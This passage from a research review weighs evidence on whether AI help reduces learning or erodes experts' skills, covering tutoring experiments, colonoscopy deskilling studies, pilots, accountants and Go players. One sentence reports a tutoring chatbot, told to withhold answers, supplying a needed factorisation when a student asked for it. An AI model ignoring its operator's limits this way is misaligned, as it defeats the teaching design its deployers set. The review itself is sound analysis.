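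The study measured correctly placed objects per minute, which mixes learning with speed and effort. People with the three-object helper did somewhat better while they had it and no differently from the control group afterwards. People with the one-object helper did no better while they had it and somewhat worse afterwards. Neither effect meets the usual 5 percent standard for significance, but the results don't fit the view that less help must be better for learning.

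Results with the three-object helper also differed by starting skill, which the average doesn't show. Among people who started out strong, those with the helper ended at 5.19 correct objects per minute and the controls at 4.82. Among people who started out weak, those with the helper ended at 2.63 and the controls at 3.36. Weaker participants tended to ask for help earlier and more often. These subgroups contain roughly twenty people each, and other research doesn't show that weak learners reliably do worse with help. *How Students Use AI Feedback Matters* (2025) reports two physics experiments on AI feedback. The weakest third of students gained in one, and the strongest third gained in the other.

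Wu and colleagues also compared people by how often they had asked for help. The 24 who asked on more than 40 percent of puzzles later placed an average of 4.15 of the six objects correctly, against 4.99 for non-users with similar starting scores, and took 50 percent longer on each puzzle. The 36 lighter users did at least as well as the non-users matched to them. As with the hint-seekers, the matching can't rule out that boredom or tiredness led people both to ask for more help and to do worse later.

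In *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?*, Chen, Judicke and colleagues (2026) followed 153 students over a longer period as they learned to write proofs in a mathematics course at Carnegie Mellon University. They randomly gave about half the students early access to two AI tools, a chatbot and an interface that commented on a student's own attempt at a proof. While only these students had the tools, their homework scores were 2.56 points higher than the other students' scores. On the next exam, taken without AI, they scored 2.47 points lower after adjustment for earlier grades. This difference was not statistically significant, but the 95 percent interval, from a loss of 5.6 points to a gain of 0.7, allows for a much larger loss than gain.

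The experiment may also understate any effect of AI. The course let students use any outside resources for homework, so the late-access half could have been asking ChatGPT all along. The experiment only compares having the course's own tools with not having them.

Once everyone had access, each additional 100 messages to the chatbot was associated with a score about 3 points lower on the next exam, while requests for comments on an attempted proof showed no such association. Chen and colleagues recommend against using an open-ended chatbot as a tutor. Their recommendation is stronger than the evidence for it, because the randomised part of the study gave people both tools together, so their effects can't be separated. In the later part, students with less confidence sent more messages. The analysis adjusts for confidence and the previous exam score, but students who had fallen behind since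 that exam would also have had more to ask.

Chen and colleagues also summarise a programming experiment by Bassner and colleagues (2026), in which people did a 90-minute exercise with a tutor that gave hints, with unrestricted ChatGPT, or with no AI. Both AI groups scored higher on the exercise, but neither showed a significant advantage afterwards in knowledge or in understanding code. Wiles and colleagues seem to have found something similar among management consultants without technical training. In Shen and Tamkin's account, AI acted as an "exoskeleton" that let the consultants do data-science tasks that were beyond them, and the ability didn't last once they lost access. As with the falling scores in claim checking, this needn't mean that the consultants lost any skill they already had.

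The clearest favourable result comes from *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* (Pardos, Bhandari and Carvalho, 2024). The researchers randomly assigned 274 people to do maths problems with help written by ChatGPT, help written by human tutors, or no help. Only the ChatGPT group learned significantly more than the group without help. It didn't differ significantly from the human-tutor group in learning or time spent, so the result doesn't show that ChatGPT's help was better than a tutor's. It does show that AI-written help can leave people knowing more than they would have without it.

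### Millions of homework problems

An hour-long experiment is weak evidence about the effects of years of everyday use. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) looked for long-run effects in the records of ALEKS, an online maths platform owned by the publisher McGraw Hill, which employs four of the five researchers. It compared word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with problems that require moving things around on a graph, which they can't. Over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 27 percent relative to graph problems. The fall was 31 percent in high school and 9 percent in middle school, with no detectable change among ten- and eleven-year-olds.

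In college placement tests, the same speed-up appeared when students took the test unsupervised, but not when someone was watching. This suggests that students had not just become more efficient, since real efficiency probably wouldn't depend on supervision.

Less time spent is a sign of less effort. To measure learning, Rismanchian and colleagues used supervised placement tests, where the odds of a correct answer on word problems fell by 25 percent relative to graph problems. A question that 60 percent of students used to get right would now be answered correctly by about 53 percent. The 95 percent interval for the fall in the odds runs from 2 to 44 percent, and the estimate is based on 6,698 answers to 66 questions, a tiny part of the dataset.

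The evidence is weakened because nobody observed any student using AI, and the time records and the test records come from different groups of students. On unsupervised tests, the odds of a correct answer on word problems rose by 85 percent. Rismanchian and colleagues argue that a change in teaching or in the student population couldn't push supervised and unsupervised results in opposite directions. That holds for any single cause, but copying during the test could explain the unsupervised rise while something else, such as a shift in what schools teach, explained part of the supervised fall. Long-run damage from AI is a reasonable explanation for these data and probably the best one, but the data can't establish it as an experiment could.

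Cruder comparisons provide even weaker evidence. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a pilot analysis in which students scored much higher on assignments done with AI available than on supervised exams. Assignments and exams also differ in format, timing and stakes, so the gap can't be attributed to AI.

### What separates the harmful cases

The losses in the randomised studies mostly appeared where the AI would, on request, do the same task that people were later tested on. GPT Base, the Trio assistant and the GPT-5 sidebar supplied finished answers. GPT Tutor withheld them, and the puzzle helper revealed at most three of six positions, so people still had to work out the rest. This distinction fits the results better than subject matter does, since losses appeared in some maths cases but not others. It also fits better than the amount of help, since GPT Tutor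 raised practice scores far more than GPT Base did.

Learning with an AI that can do the whole exercise doesn't always leave people less able to work without it. The unrestricted ChatGPT in Bassner and colleagues' experiment could presumably have done the whole exercise, and Chen and colleagues mention no loss there. Telling a model to withhold answers also doesn't guarantee that it will. The chatbot in the proof course was told not to give final answers or complete proof steps, but when one student typed "Tell me the answer", it supplied the factorisation that the proof needed.

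The studies divide in almost the same way by when they tested people, which is a problem for this explanation. Bastani and colleagues, Shen and Tamkin, and Liu and colleagues all tested people straight after practice. The proof students sat their exam as part of an ordinary course and showed no clear loss, and the people who had checked claims with Althea did no worse than the control group ten days later. Perhaps some of the harm wears off by the next day. But Liu and colleagues cite a randomised trial by Barcaui (2025) that found lasting losses among undergraduates after coursework done with AI. An experiment that gave the same people an immediate and a delayed test would help show whether the harm wears off.

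For AI help to reduce what people learn, they must also be able to learn by practising alone. In the fraction and puzzle experiments, everyone who made a mistake then saw the correct solution. Reviewers who work alone often never find out which errors they missed, so a trainee reviewer might learn less from unassisted practice than the control groups did, and therefore lose less by using an assistant.

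Most of these people were also learning to produce answers rather than to judge them. A trainee reviewer mainly needs to learn to find faults. If the pattern in these studies carries over, an assistant that marks the faulty line would harm learning more than one that explains what the code is supposed to do, even if trainees reviewed equally well with either one. There is hardly any evidence on this apart from the four Trio developers who relied on the assistant for debugging, but it would be fairly easy to test.

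## Do experienced practitioners lose skills they already had?

Most people in the experiments described so far were beginners, who had little skill to lose. The best-known evidence that experienced practitioners get worse after working with AI comes from colonoscopy, but it is weaker than its reputation suggests, and two other colonoscopy studies found no decline. Research on pilots and accountants is stronger evidence that experts can lose a skill, but the people studied had hardly used the skill for years.

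### Nineteen doctors in Poland

During a colonoscopy, doctors look for adenomas, benign growths that can turn into cancer, and remove the ones they find. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one. Patients of doctors with higher rates tend to develop fewer cancers later.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that installed an AI polyp detector at the end of 2021. From then on, the date of the colonoscopy determined whether the detector was on, so doctors couldn't choose. The study compared 795 colonoscopies from roughly the three months before installation with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI. It left out the first 100 at each clinic after installation,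 while doctors were getting used to the system. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years' experience.

The detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points, from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. The 95 percent interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. Healthcare in Europe (2025) quotes the journal's accompanying comment, which called the study the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling. By July 2026, *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) had reported evidence that deskilling had begun in medicine and other fields.

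### What else changed that winter

The patients before and after were different people, and the later ones may have had fewer adenomas. In Michigan Public's *Research suggests doctors might quickly become dependent on AI* (2025), Johan Hulleman, who studies reliance on AI at Manchester University, suggests that age might explain the drop. The Polish doctors did find adenomas in 35.6 percent of patients aged 60 or over and only 14.8 percent of younger ones. But for age alone to lower the overall rate by six points, the share of older patients would have had to fall by almost 30 percentage points, and the median age fell only from 62 to 59. The later group also included more men, who tend to have more adenomas. After adjustment for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31 percent lower than before.

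Statistical adjustment can't correct for differences that nobody recorded. The reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for 35 percent of the earlier patients and 40 percent of the later ones. The two groups also had their colonoscopies in different seasons, as *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, expects that some confounding remains and criticizes the original paper for not detailing how the researchers selected patients.

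The figures for each clinic, some of which have to be worked out by subtraction, give some support to that complaint.

| Clinic | Adenoma found, before AI | Adenoma found, AI off, after installation | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58 of 197 (29.4%) | 33 of 157 (21.0%) | −8.4 |
| 2 | 43 of 198 (21.7%) | 23 of 110 (20.9%) | −0.8 |
| 3 | 79 of 199 (39.7%) | 53 of 192 (27.6%) | −12.1 |
| 4 | 46 of 201 (22.9%) | 36 of 189 (19.0%) | −3.8 |

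Four clinics each contributed almost exactly 200 colonoscopies from the first period. This looks more like a quota than a full count, although Budzyń and colleagues say they included all eligible procedures.

The decline was also uneven. The Hospitalist quotes Budzyń and Romańczyk saying that a drop in several centres and among most doctors "points to a genuine change in behavior". All four clinics declined, but one fell by less than a point, and without clinic 3 the overall fall would be 4.5 points, which chance could explain. The rate for the five female doctors fell from 37.5 to 22.4 percent, while the rate for the fourteen male doctors fell from 25.2 to 22.4 percent, which chance could easily explain.

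In a commentary in UCSF CODEX's *AI exposure and clinicians deskilling in colonoscopy*, gastroenterologist Shazia Siddique concludes that the best performers are at the greatest risk. Budzyń and colleagues are more cautious, because a clinic that has had an unusually good three months will usually look worse in the next three. This effect, regression to the mean, could explain why clinic 3 fell the most, but not why the average for all four clinics fell.

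The doctors were apparently much busier as well. The study covers 795 colonoscopies from the first period and 1,382 from the second, of which 734 were done with AI. Rosenbluth, in *¿La IA hace que los médicos se vuelvan peores?*, raises the possibility that doctors paid less attention to each examination. Budzyń and colleagues put the increase down mainly to Poland's suspension of its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists. They accept that this may have affected the result. It could have done so in two ways, by hurrying the doctors and by changing which patients they saw. (If the earlier figures do reflect a quota, the real increase in workload was smaller.)

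Withdrawal times would show whether the doctors were hurrying. Doctors inspect the bowel while they slowly pull the camera out, so a doctor who is short of time can pull it out faster. The study has no data on withdrawal times. Zhou considers this an important gap, and the researchers list it among their limitations.

Critics also point to outcomes that didn't fall. The doctors found 0.062 advanced adenomas per colonoscopy before and 0.063 after, and six cancers before and eight after. Siddique argues that cancers and large polyps are easier to see than small ones, so a less attentive doctor would still find them. That seems reasonable, but there were too few advanced adenomas to be sure that detection held up. The interval around the difference includes a drop of about half.

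The hardest figure to explain is the detection rate with the AI switched on, which was 25.3 percent. That is three points lower than before the doctors had any AI, though the difference could be chance. If the doctors had only become worse at working alone, their detection rate with the AI should have been at least as high as before. A change in patients or a heavier workload would lower detection rates both with and without the AI, as would a loss of attention that the AI only partly made up for.

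Budzyń and colleagues prefer the last kind of explanation, and suggest that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors whom AI had already made worse. A large American study makes that less likely as a general explanation. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) covers more than 334,000 colonoscopies at veterans' hospitals, 42 that had received AI detectors and 97 that served as controls. AI raised detection at every skill level. Deskilling does not explain that result well if the doctors at the control hospitals had no detector to grow dependent on.

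Several doctors wrote to the journal about the Polish study, including van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. Levartovsky and Kopylov pointed out that the study's main measure leaves out sessile serrated lesions, which look different from ordinary adenomas. In replying to both letters, the study's researchers agree that any deskilling could be worse for these lesions, because finding them takes more mental effort. They also describe their study as designed to generate hypotheses, and say trials must now determine "whether this effect is genuine".

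### Two studies that found no decline

The closest thing to a replication so far is a Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026). Mori also worked on the Polish study. Thirteen doctors did 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more in 28.3 percent of their colonoscopies before AI, 26.7 percent with it and 27.2 percent after it was removed.

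The interval around the before-and-after comparison runs from a fall of about 5 points to a rise of about 2, so a decline as steep as the Polish one is unlikely, but a smaller one is possible. The Norwegian measure also leaves out the smallest polyps. If the Polish doctors were mainly missing tiny adenomas, which would fit their steady detection of advanced ones, this measure might not have detected the same problem in Norway.

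Pedersen and colleagues suggest another way to reconcile the results. The Polish doctors were alternating between days with AI and days without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it entirely by the last phase. A habit of relying on the detector might carry over to the days without it, then disappear once doctors stop using it. That would be good news, because a decline that reverses so easily is probably not a loss of skill.

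The experienced Norwegians may never have come to rely on the AI. It didn't improve their detection rate, and Pedersen and colleagues wonder whether they were reluctant to use it properly. Yet they did about 180 AI-assisted colonoscopies each, while the Polish doctors averaged about 40 in the months studied, not counting the familiarisation period. If exposure alone eroded skill, the Norwegians should have lost more of it than the Polish doctors did.

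The seven less experienced Norwegians improved from 31.9 to 39.5 percent while the AI was on, but after its removal their performance did not differ reliably from their starting level. Similarly, in the claim-checking results, help raised performance only while people had it.

A Japanese study is a better test of the carry-over idea. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues followed a hospital in Yokohama from 2021 to 2023, when half of its examination rooms had AI detectors. They analysed 4,712 colonoscopies, matched so that the patients with and without AI were similar. As in Poland, examinations with and without AI took place in the same months. Detection without AI did not decline over the three years, and doctors who started with detection rates of 25 percent or more kept improving. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial in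 the same journal, calls this robust evidence against deskilling. It also says that the Polish decline was greatest among less experienced doctors, which is wrong because that study had no inexperienced doctors.

"Robust" is too strong because the research had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI. Doctors tend to improve over three years anyway, so a steady or rising rate could hide some harm from AI. According to the editorial, developers of the detector also took part in the research.

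The patients may not have been so well matched either. According to a letter, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), doctors found invasive cancer at more than twice the rate when the AI was off. The letter attributes this to the AI distracting doctors with trivial growths. But invasive cancers are usually hard to overlook, so a twofold difference suggests that sicker patients ended up in the rooms without AI. That would have raised the unassisted detection rate and could have hidden a decline in the doctors' skill.

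### Waiting for the green box

Even if the Polish decline was real and AI caused it, it might not be deskilling, because the doctors had hardly stopped using the skill. They did an average of 34 colonoscopies each without AI in the second period, compared with 42 in the first. Hulleman finds it implausible that anyone would lose in three months a skill built up over decades. Budzyń and colleagues make a similar point in defending their result, arguing that gradual changes over time can't explain it because such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much in skill over so short a period. If so, the doctors probably kept their skill after they started using AI, and what changed was how they applied that skill.

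Romańczyk explains the drop this way. The detector draws a green box around a possible polyp, and he told Michigan Public that doctors are "subconsciously waiting for the green box" and paying less attention. An experiment that the researchers cite found that people's eyes travelled a shorter distance over the image when a polyp detector was running. Hulleman's research found that non-experts did worse at reading mammograms when they knew they could call on AI at the press of a button. But the people in both experiments had the AI available. The Polish doctors knew when it was off, so his explanation holds only if the habit of waiting for the box persisted on days without the AI.

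Van de Sande and colleagues offer a third explanation, in which doctors gradually shift their effort from what AI does well to other parts of the job, such as exposing the whole bowel lining or deciding what to do about a growth. If so, their detection rate without AI could fall while their other work improves. However, nothing in the Polish data shows that the doctors got better at anything else.

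The simplest way to tell these explanations apart would have been to remove the AI and see how quickly detection recovered. In Science in Poland's *Polish study finds AI may affect doctors' diagnostic accuracy*, Romańczyk said this was impossible because the groups of patients referred to the clinics had changed. He also said the team doesn't know whether doctors see less without AI or examine patients differently. For now, reduced attention fits the Polish study better than lost skill does, but a difference in patients or workload remains a serious alternative explanation.

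### What pilots forget

Pilots have worked with automation for much longer than doctors have. On a modern airliner, the autopilot does most of the flying, and a map display shows the crew where they are. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft reasonably well, even when they said they rarely practised. They had more frequent and more serious problems with mental tasks that automation normally handled, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without the map, deciding which navigational step came next, and recognising that an instrument had failed.

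Manual skill fades too. In *Flying the Needles*, Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) had 126 airline pilots fly a landing approach by hand, using only basic instruments. Long-haul pilots, who make few flights a month, strayed further from the correct path than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted precision better than total flying experience or the time since flight school. In *The Relationship Between Manual Handling Performance and Recent Flying Experience in Air Transport Pilots*, Ebbatson, Harris and colleagues (2010) also linked recent hand-flying to how well airline pilots controlled an aircraft. These findings don't necessarily conflict with Casner's, since a pilot can become less precise and still fly acceptably.

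Low effort is a less convincing explanation here than in colonoscopy, because pilots being graded in a simulator have good reason to try. But none of the three studies tested the same pilots before and after years of automated flying. Long-haul and short-haul pilots may differ in other ways, and some of Casner's pilots may never have been especially good at navigating without a map.

Feedback may partly explain why pilots' thinking skills fade before their handling skills. A pilot who drifts off course while flying by hand sees a needle move and corrects it, but gets no such signal after forgetting the next step of a procedure. The two kinds of skill also get different amounts of practice under automation. Someone supervising an autopilot still looks at the instruments, whereas someone with a map display doesn't need to work out the aircraft's position. Attention seems to matter too, since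 performance on the thinking tasks was related to how often pilots' minds wandered while the automation was flying.

Reviewing is mostly this second kind of work. Recognising a failed instrument means noticing that a plausible reading is wrong, and reviewers of code or factual claims do something very similar. Colonoscopy is a mixture, because the doctor steers a camera by hand while searching the image by eye. Casner's results suggest looking at which steps the assistant has taken over completely. If a tool traces every path by which customer data can leave a program, a code reviewer may forget how to trace those paths even while reading code all day.

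### Accountants without their software

*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) describes the case closest to office reviewing. Staff at an accounting firm had relied for years on software that automated the management of fixed assets, the long-lasting property whose falling value accountants have to track. After the firm stopped using the software, it became clear that staff no longer knew how to do work that had once been routine.

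Rinta-Kahila and colleagues describe a self-reinforcing loss of skill. As people relied on the software more, they became complacent, watched it less closely, did less to maintain their own knowledge and checked its results less carefully. Their skills then declined, which made them rely on it even more. Staff and managers did not necessarily notice, because the work kept getting done.

In this case, years of reduced effort led to the loss of skill, so the two are not rival explanations. Once the software was gone, trying harder was not enough to bring the knowledge back. This makes the case better evidence of actual deskilling than the colonoscopy study, even though it covers a single firm and relies on people's accounts rather than on tests before and after. It may also include some never-skilling among staff who joined after the software arrived.

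Losing a skill matters only if someone needs it again. Robert Wachter, a physician whom Rosenbluth interviewed, notes that many doctors today would struggle to examine a heart without a stethoscope, and that nobody sees this as a problem. The accountants' firm, however, did need the lost skill again. Omer Ahmad, a gastroenterologist, argues in the same article that doctors supervising medical AI will need their skills too, because they have to notice when the AI's performance deteriorates.

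### Go players who got better

Exposure to AI has also made some experts better at working alone. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021, using a strong Go program to estimate how much each move helped or hurt the player's chances. Players' decisions became significantly better after superhuman programs appeared. Players also made more new moves, and these tended to be better than earlier new moves.

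Since a program did the scoring, players who had learned to play more like a program would score higher. This is a minor objection in Go, because the programs do win. It would be a serious one for reviewers, who could agree with their assistant more often just by learning its mistakes.

Professional players study with AI between games, but in a match they must choose their own moves, and they find out whether they won. The accountants had no such practice or feedback. The Polish and Japanese doctors kept some practice, since they still did about half of their colonoscopies without AI, but they never learned which adenomas they had missed.

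The evidence makes it likely that experts can lose skills when automation does nearly all of the relevant work for years. It doesn't show that a few months of part-time AI use has the same effect. Reduced attention would explain any decline over such a short period at least as well as lost skill would. Most reviewers who use an assistant all day are more like the accountants than the doctors, because they have no regular days without it. Nobody has yet followed a group of these reviewers long enough to see whether they lose skills.

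## Why does some help teach and other help replace learning?

Help tends to replace learning when it does the thinking the learner needs to practise. Psychologists studied this long before chatbots could answer questions, and their findings explain much of the pattern in the maths and programming experiments. Researchers have also begun to test assistants that leave more of the thinking to the user.

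### What people keep from practice

Even without AI, a practice score poorly predicts what someone will be able to do later, and easy, accurate practice can teach less than harder practice. Trattner, whose Verification Learning Theory builds on research on this, cites reviews by Schmidt and Bjork (1992) and Soderstrom and Bjork (2015). Psychologists call an obstacle that lowers scores during practice but raises them later a "desirable difficulty". Having to find the faulty line in a program may be one, but struggling with a badly designed review screen isn't, because effort irrelevant to the skill doesn't improve it.

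People also remember answers better when they produce them than when they are given them, which psychologists call the generation effect. To produce an answer, people have to search what they already know and connect it to the problem. Even a failed attempt can teach them something if they then see the correct answer. Practice carries over best to tests that call for the same kind of thinking, so a reviewer who works out why a code change exposes customer records gets more useful practice for the next such change than one who reads a warning about it.

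Using a piece of knowledge strengthens the memory of it, which then fades until the next use. Uses spread over days or weeks build a more lasting memory than the same number of uses in one sitting. If a tool checks permissions on every change, the reviewer never has to recall how to check them. A trainee would learn the method slowly, and an expert might gradually forget it, as the accountants seem to have done.

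Feedback can also hinder learning. The guidance hypothesis, from research on movement skills, holds that feedback after every attempt steers learners towards the right action but also makes them depend on it. They get less practice at noticing their own errors, so they do worse once the feedback stops. The idea may not fully apply to reviewing, which is mostly judgement rather than movement. The closest parallel Trattner cites is from tutoring software, where students who click through the hints to reach the answer learn less, although they may also be weaker or less interested to begin with. Reviewers often get too little feedback and probably need more, but only after they have made a judgement.

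Telling reviewers to learn from their assistant is unlikely to help much by itself. In experiments by Hyde and Jenkins (1973), people who processed words in the same way remembered about as many whether or not they knew they were supposed to learn them. An instruction to learn helps only if it changes what people do with the material.

### Explanations without a verdict

An assistant can explain something without recommending an answer. Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, tested whether leaving out the recommendation affects learning. Participants chose which of two meals had more fat, protein, fibre or carbohydrate. Each question depended on one fact, such as avocados being high in fat. Each fact came up three times: once to test what people already knew, once with some form of help or feedback, and once to test what they had learned.

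The researchers measured learning as a share of the possible improvement:

learning = (score after − score before) / (1 − score before)

Someone who went from 50 to 67 percent correct would have gained 17 of a possible 50 points, or 0.34. For people whose scores fell, the researchers divided the change by the earlier score instead. Everyone answered some questions with a simulated AI, some with only "Correct" or "Not quite" after their answer, and some with that feedback plus an explanation.

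| Help from the AI | People | Learning with the AI | Learning from "Correct" or "Not quite" | Learning from feedback with an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation, before the person answered | 251 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| Recommendation and explanation, after a first answer that the person could change | 268 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| Explanation only, before the person answered | 221 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.32 |

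All three kinds of AI help improved people's choices while they had it. But people learned more with help than with feedback alone only when the AI explained the relevant fact and left the choice to them.

The middle row suggests that having reviewers decide before they see the AI's verdict is not enough to protect their skills. Gajos and Mamykina had expected that approach to work. Its failure fits Trattner's health-claim experiment, in which people who judged the evidence before seeing the verdict showed no detectable advantage later. In Gajos and Mamykina's experiment, the same explanations taught people well when given as feedback, so the content wasn't the problem. Perhaps people took an explanation more seriously when it came from human experts, or when it was feedback on their own answers. They may also have accepted or rejected the AI's answer without thinking about the reasons. The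 experiment can't distinguish these possibilities.

None of the experiments directly compared an explanation alone with an explanation plus a recommendation. The third experiment recruited mostly paid workers, and the first two mostly volunteers. But a repeat of the third with volunteers gave the same results, so recruitment probably doesn't explain the difference. The screen design also differed, with arrows pointing to the explanation in the third experiment and to the recommended answer in the others. Gajos and Mamykina think this mattered little, because people learned from the feedback explanations without any arrows.

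The AI in the study was always right. The final questions came within minutes, so the study can't show whether the learning lasted. The explanations also made the task very easy to finish, since someone who reads that avocados are high in fat only has to spot the avocado. An assistant for code reviewers might similarly report that a function looks up records by customer number and that the number comes from the user's request. A trained reviewer would see the danger, but a beginner might not, and would then neither decide well nor learn from the explanation. Even in the meal task, people who enjoy effortful thinking learned more from the explanations alone (0.39) than people who enjoy it less (0.26).

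### Explaining the likely mistake

A recommendation doesn't always prevent learning. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024), Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues asked people to choose the best of seven exercises for a series of fictional characters. One was Natalie, who is 62 and wants to build muscle and become more flexible. The AI recommended Pilates. A conventional explanation listed every reason for that choice. A contrastive explanation told people that many would choose resistance training, then explained why Pilates would do more for Natalie's flexibility. To predict the likely mistake, the researchers trained a model on choices that ordinary people had made without help.

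Participants did five tasks alone, 14 with one kind of help or none, then five more alone. After adjustment for their first scores, those who had seen contrastive explanations got 47 percent of the final tasks right, compared with 32 percent for those who had practised without AI. Another group, who chose first and then saw an explanation comparing the AI's choice with their own, got 43 percent right, which wasn't significantly different from the 47 percent. Participants also learned significantly more from contrastive explanations than from conventional ones, and were no less accurate while they had the AI.

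The advantage over practising without AI is probably somewhat exaggerated, because Buçinca and colleagues removed people who scored below 20 percent from the AI groups but apparently not from the group without AI. The comparison between the two kinds of explanation is more reliable, since both groups were screened the same way. But a gap of 15 points on five tasks is less than one extra correct answer per person, and the study measured only short-term learning.

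It is also unclear how much the predicted mistake mattered. Another group saw the AI's choice compared with a random alternative and learned less, but the difference was marginally significant. Some of the benefit may come from comparing any two options.

Unlike the people who judged meals, these participants learned despite seeing a recommendation. One possible reason is that the same three considerations (intensity, goals and preferences) came up in all 14 assisted tasks, whereas people in the meal experiments had help with each fact only once. The exercise AI also made mistakes in about four of the 14 tasks, so people had some reason to examine its arguments.

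A contrastive explanation for a code reviewer might read, "Many reviewers would approve this because the user has to log in, but nothing checks that the record belongs to that user." An organisation would need to know which mistakes its reviewers tend to make to write such explanations. It could collect these mistakes from unassisted reviews, if it still has any.

### Thinking aloud with an assistant

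How people talk to an assistant can also change how much it does for them. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) studied adults who played the end of a board game with an AI coach and then played similar positions alone. The researchers gave the coach the best move each time, and it would reveal that move to anyone who asked. They first found a pattern among 139 people playing Connect Four, then tested it with 111 people playing Othello, a game won by the player with more discs on the 64-square board.

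In Othello, people who more often explained their own thinking to the coach later played better alone, with a correlation of 0.36. People who more often asked for the best move played better with the coach (0.38) but worse alone (−0.22). Overall, people who scored higher with the coach tended to score lower afterwards without it.

One participant opened with "where?!" and then typed "now?" four times in a conversation that lasted 68 seconds. They narrowly won the assisted game with 33 discs, then averaged 24 in the two games alone. Another participant told the coach that White couldn't take a certain corner, and the coach explained that White could capture along the diagonal. The player replied, "I didn't realize diagonal counts," and then averaged 36 discs alone. The coach could correct this misunderstanding only because the player had stated it.

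As with the Trio developers, people chose how to use the assistant, and those who think carefully about a board may be more likely both to describe their thinking and to play well later. Li and colleagues adjusted for the quality of people's first unaided move, their confidence in it and their rating of their own skill, and the association remained. But they acknowledge that these measures barely predicted how well people played even without AI, so adjusting for them does little to rule out such differences between people.

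On average, people who had used the AI coach did no better once they were alone than a group of 100 people who played without it throughout. Those who thought aloud in at least 40 percent of their messages held 1.8 more discs per game than the group without AI, which Li and colleagues interpret as a gain over unassisted play. But this compares some of the most talkative players with everyone in the other group, including people who would have said very little, so it doesn't show that thinking aloud with AI works better than practising alone.

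Thinking aloud can also be a way of asking for the answer. When people named a move and asked whether it was good, the coach was much more likely to tell them the best move than when they thought aloud in other ways. A reviewer who types "I think this is safe, right?" may get a verdict just as quickly as one who asks for it outright.

### Could a flawless assistant teach less?

According to Trattner's theory, people may become better at judging claims alone if they practise with an assistant they know to be fallible than if they practise with one that is always right. The theory applies when people see a correct explanation after each claim, from a source other than the assistant. Its central idea is that they learn mainly by checking the evidence themselves before they read the explanation, and that they check less when they trust the assistant more.

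The first part of the model describes how trust changes:

perceived reliability = (κρ₀ + m) / (κ + n)

Here ρ₀ is the reliability that people hear about at the start, κ is the weight they give that figure, measured in verdicts, n is the number of verdicts they have seen since, and m is how many of those were right. Suppose a company tells trainees that its assistant is right 80 percent of the time, and they give this statement the weight of 10 verdicts. If four of the next 20 verdicts are wrong, perceived reliability stays at 0.80. If all 20 are right, it rises to (10 × 0.8 + 20) / (10 + 20), or 0.93, so a warning about the assistant's mistakes wears off if it never makes one.

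The second part turns trust into a chance of checking. Trattner assumes that people check more when they are confident in their own judgement and less when checking takes more effort. With the middle values from the ranges in Trattner's simulation, the formula for an average person and an average claim is:

chance of checking = 1 / (1 + e^(2 − 12.5 × (1 − perceived reliability)))

This gives 62 percent when perceived reliability is 0.80, 24 percent when it is 0.93 and 12 percent when people believe the assistant is always right. The percentages only illustrate the model, because nobody has measured the values behind them.

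The third part concerns memory. Each practice claim adds to the person's memory of the rule that decides it:

strength = ln(e^β + Σ w × age^(−d))

The term β is how well the reviewer knew the rule before practice. Each claim adds a memory trace of weight w, which fades with age at rate d. A check has a weight of 1, even if the reviewer reaches the wrong answer, while an explanation read without checking has a much smaller weight. If that weight were 0.15, about seven such explanations would add as much as one check. Traces fade faster if the rule is already fresh in memory during practice, so traces from checks spread over several weeks last longer than those from checks crammed into one session.

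Some tasks force people to check, no matter how much they trust the assistant. Suppose someone claims that a sports drink improves the performance of adults who don't exercise regularly, but the only trial was in trained athletes. The assistant correctly concludes that the evidence is insufficient. A trainee who has to give only a verdict can copy it. Trattner suggests asking instead which change to the trial would alter the conclusion: running it in adults who don't exercise, using younger athletes, extending it from eight weeks to ten, or testing cycling instead of running. The first option is correct, but the trainee can't tell that from the assistant's verdict and has to think about whom the trial studied.

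If everyone has to check the assistant's verdicts, trust should no longer affect how much they learn. The theory therefore predicts that people will learn more from a fallible assistant than from a flawless one when they can copy its verdicts, but not when they have to check them. It also predicts that warning people about errors will improve learning even if the assistant makes none, though less than actual errors would.

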